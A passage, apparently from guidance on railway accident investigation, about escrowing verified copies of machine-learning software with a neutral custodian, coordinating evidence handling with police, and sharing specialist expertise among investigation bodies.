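A railway can reduce this dependence by having the manufacturer deposit a working copy of every authorised version with a neutral custodian, along with a few test recordings and their correct outputs. After an event, investigators first check the copy's fingerprint against the authority's register and run the test recordings. If the outputs match, they can replay the event without the manufacturer. The copy should include the test interface that D-RISE needs. Some tools also need the model's parameters, which a manufacturer may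 agree to release only under a confidentiality agreement or on its own premises, with an outside expert present.

The police may want the same evidence. The guidance advises investigation bodies to agree with the police in advance on how to share it, and to consult them before any test that would destroy it. Copying a recording normally does no damage, but switching on a faulty computer can change the state that caused the error, so both sides should agree on who switches it on and when.

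Small countries will not have a machine-learning specialist on call for an event that may never happen. Their investigation bodies can ask those of other countries for help, and the guidance suggests that the network could compile a list of each body's expertise. The operator's spare unit, however, has to be at the depot, with someone on duty who has practised using it, because the decision to suspend or continue may depend on it the same evening.
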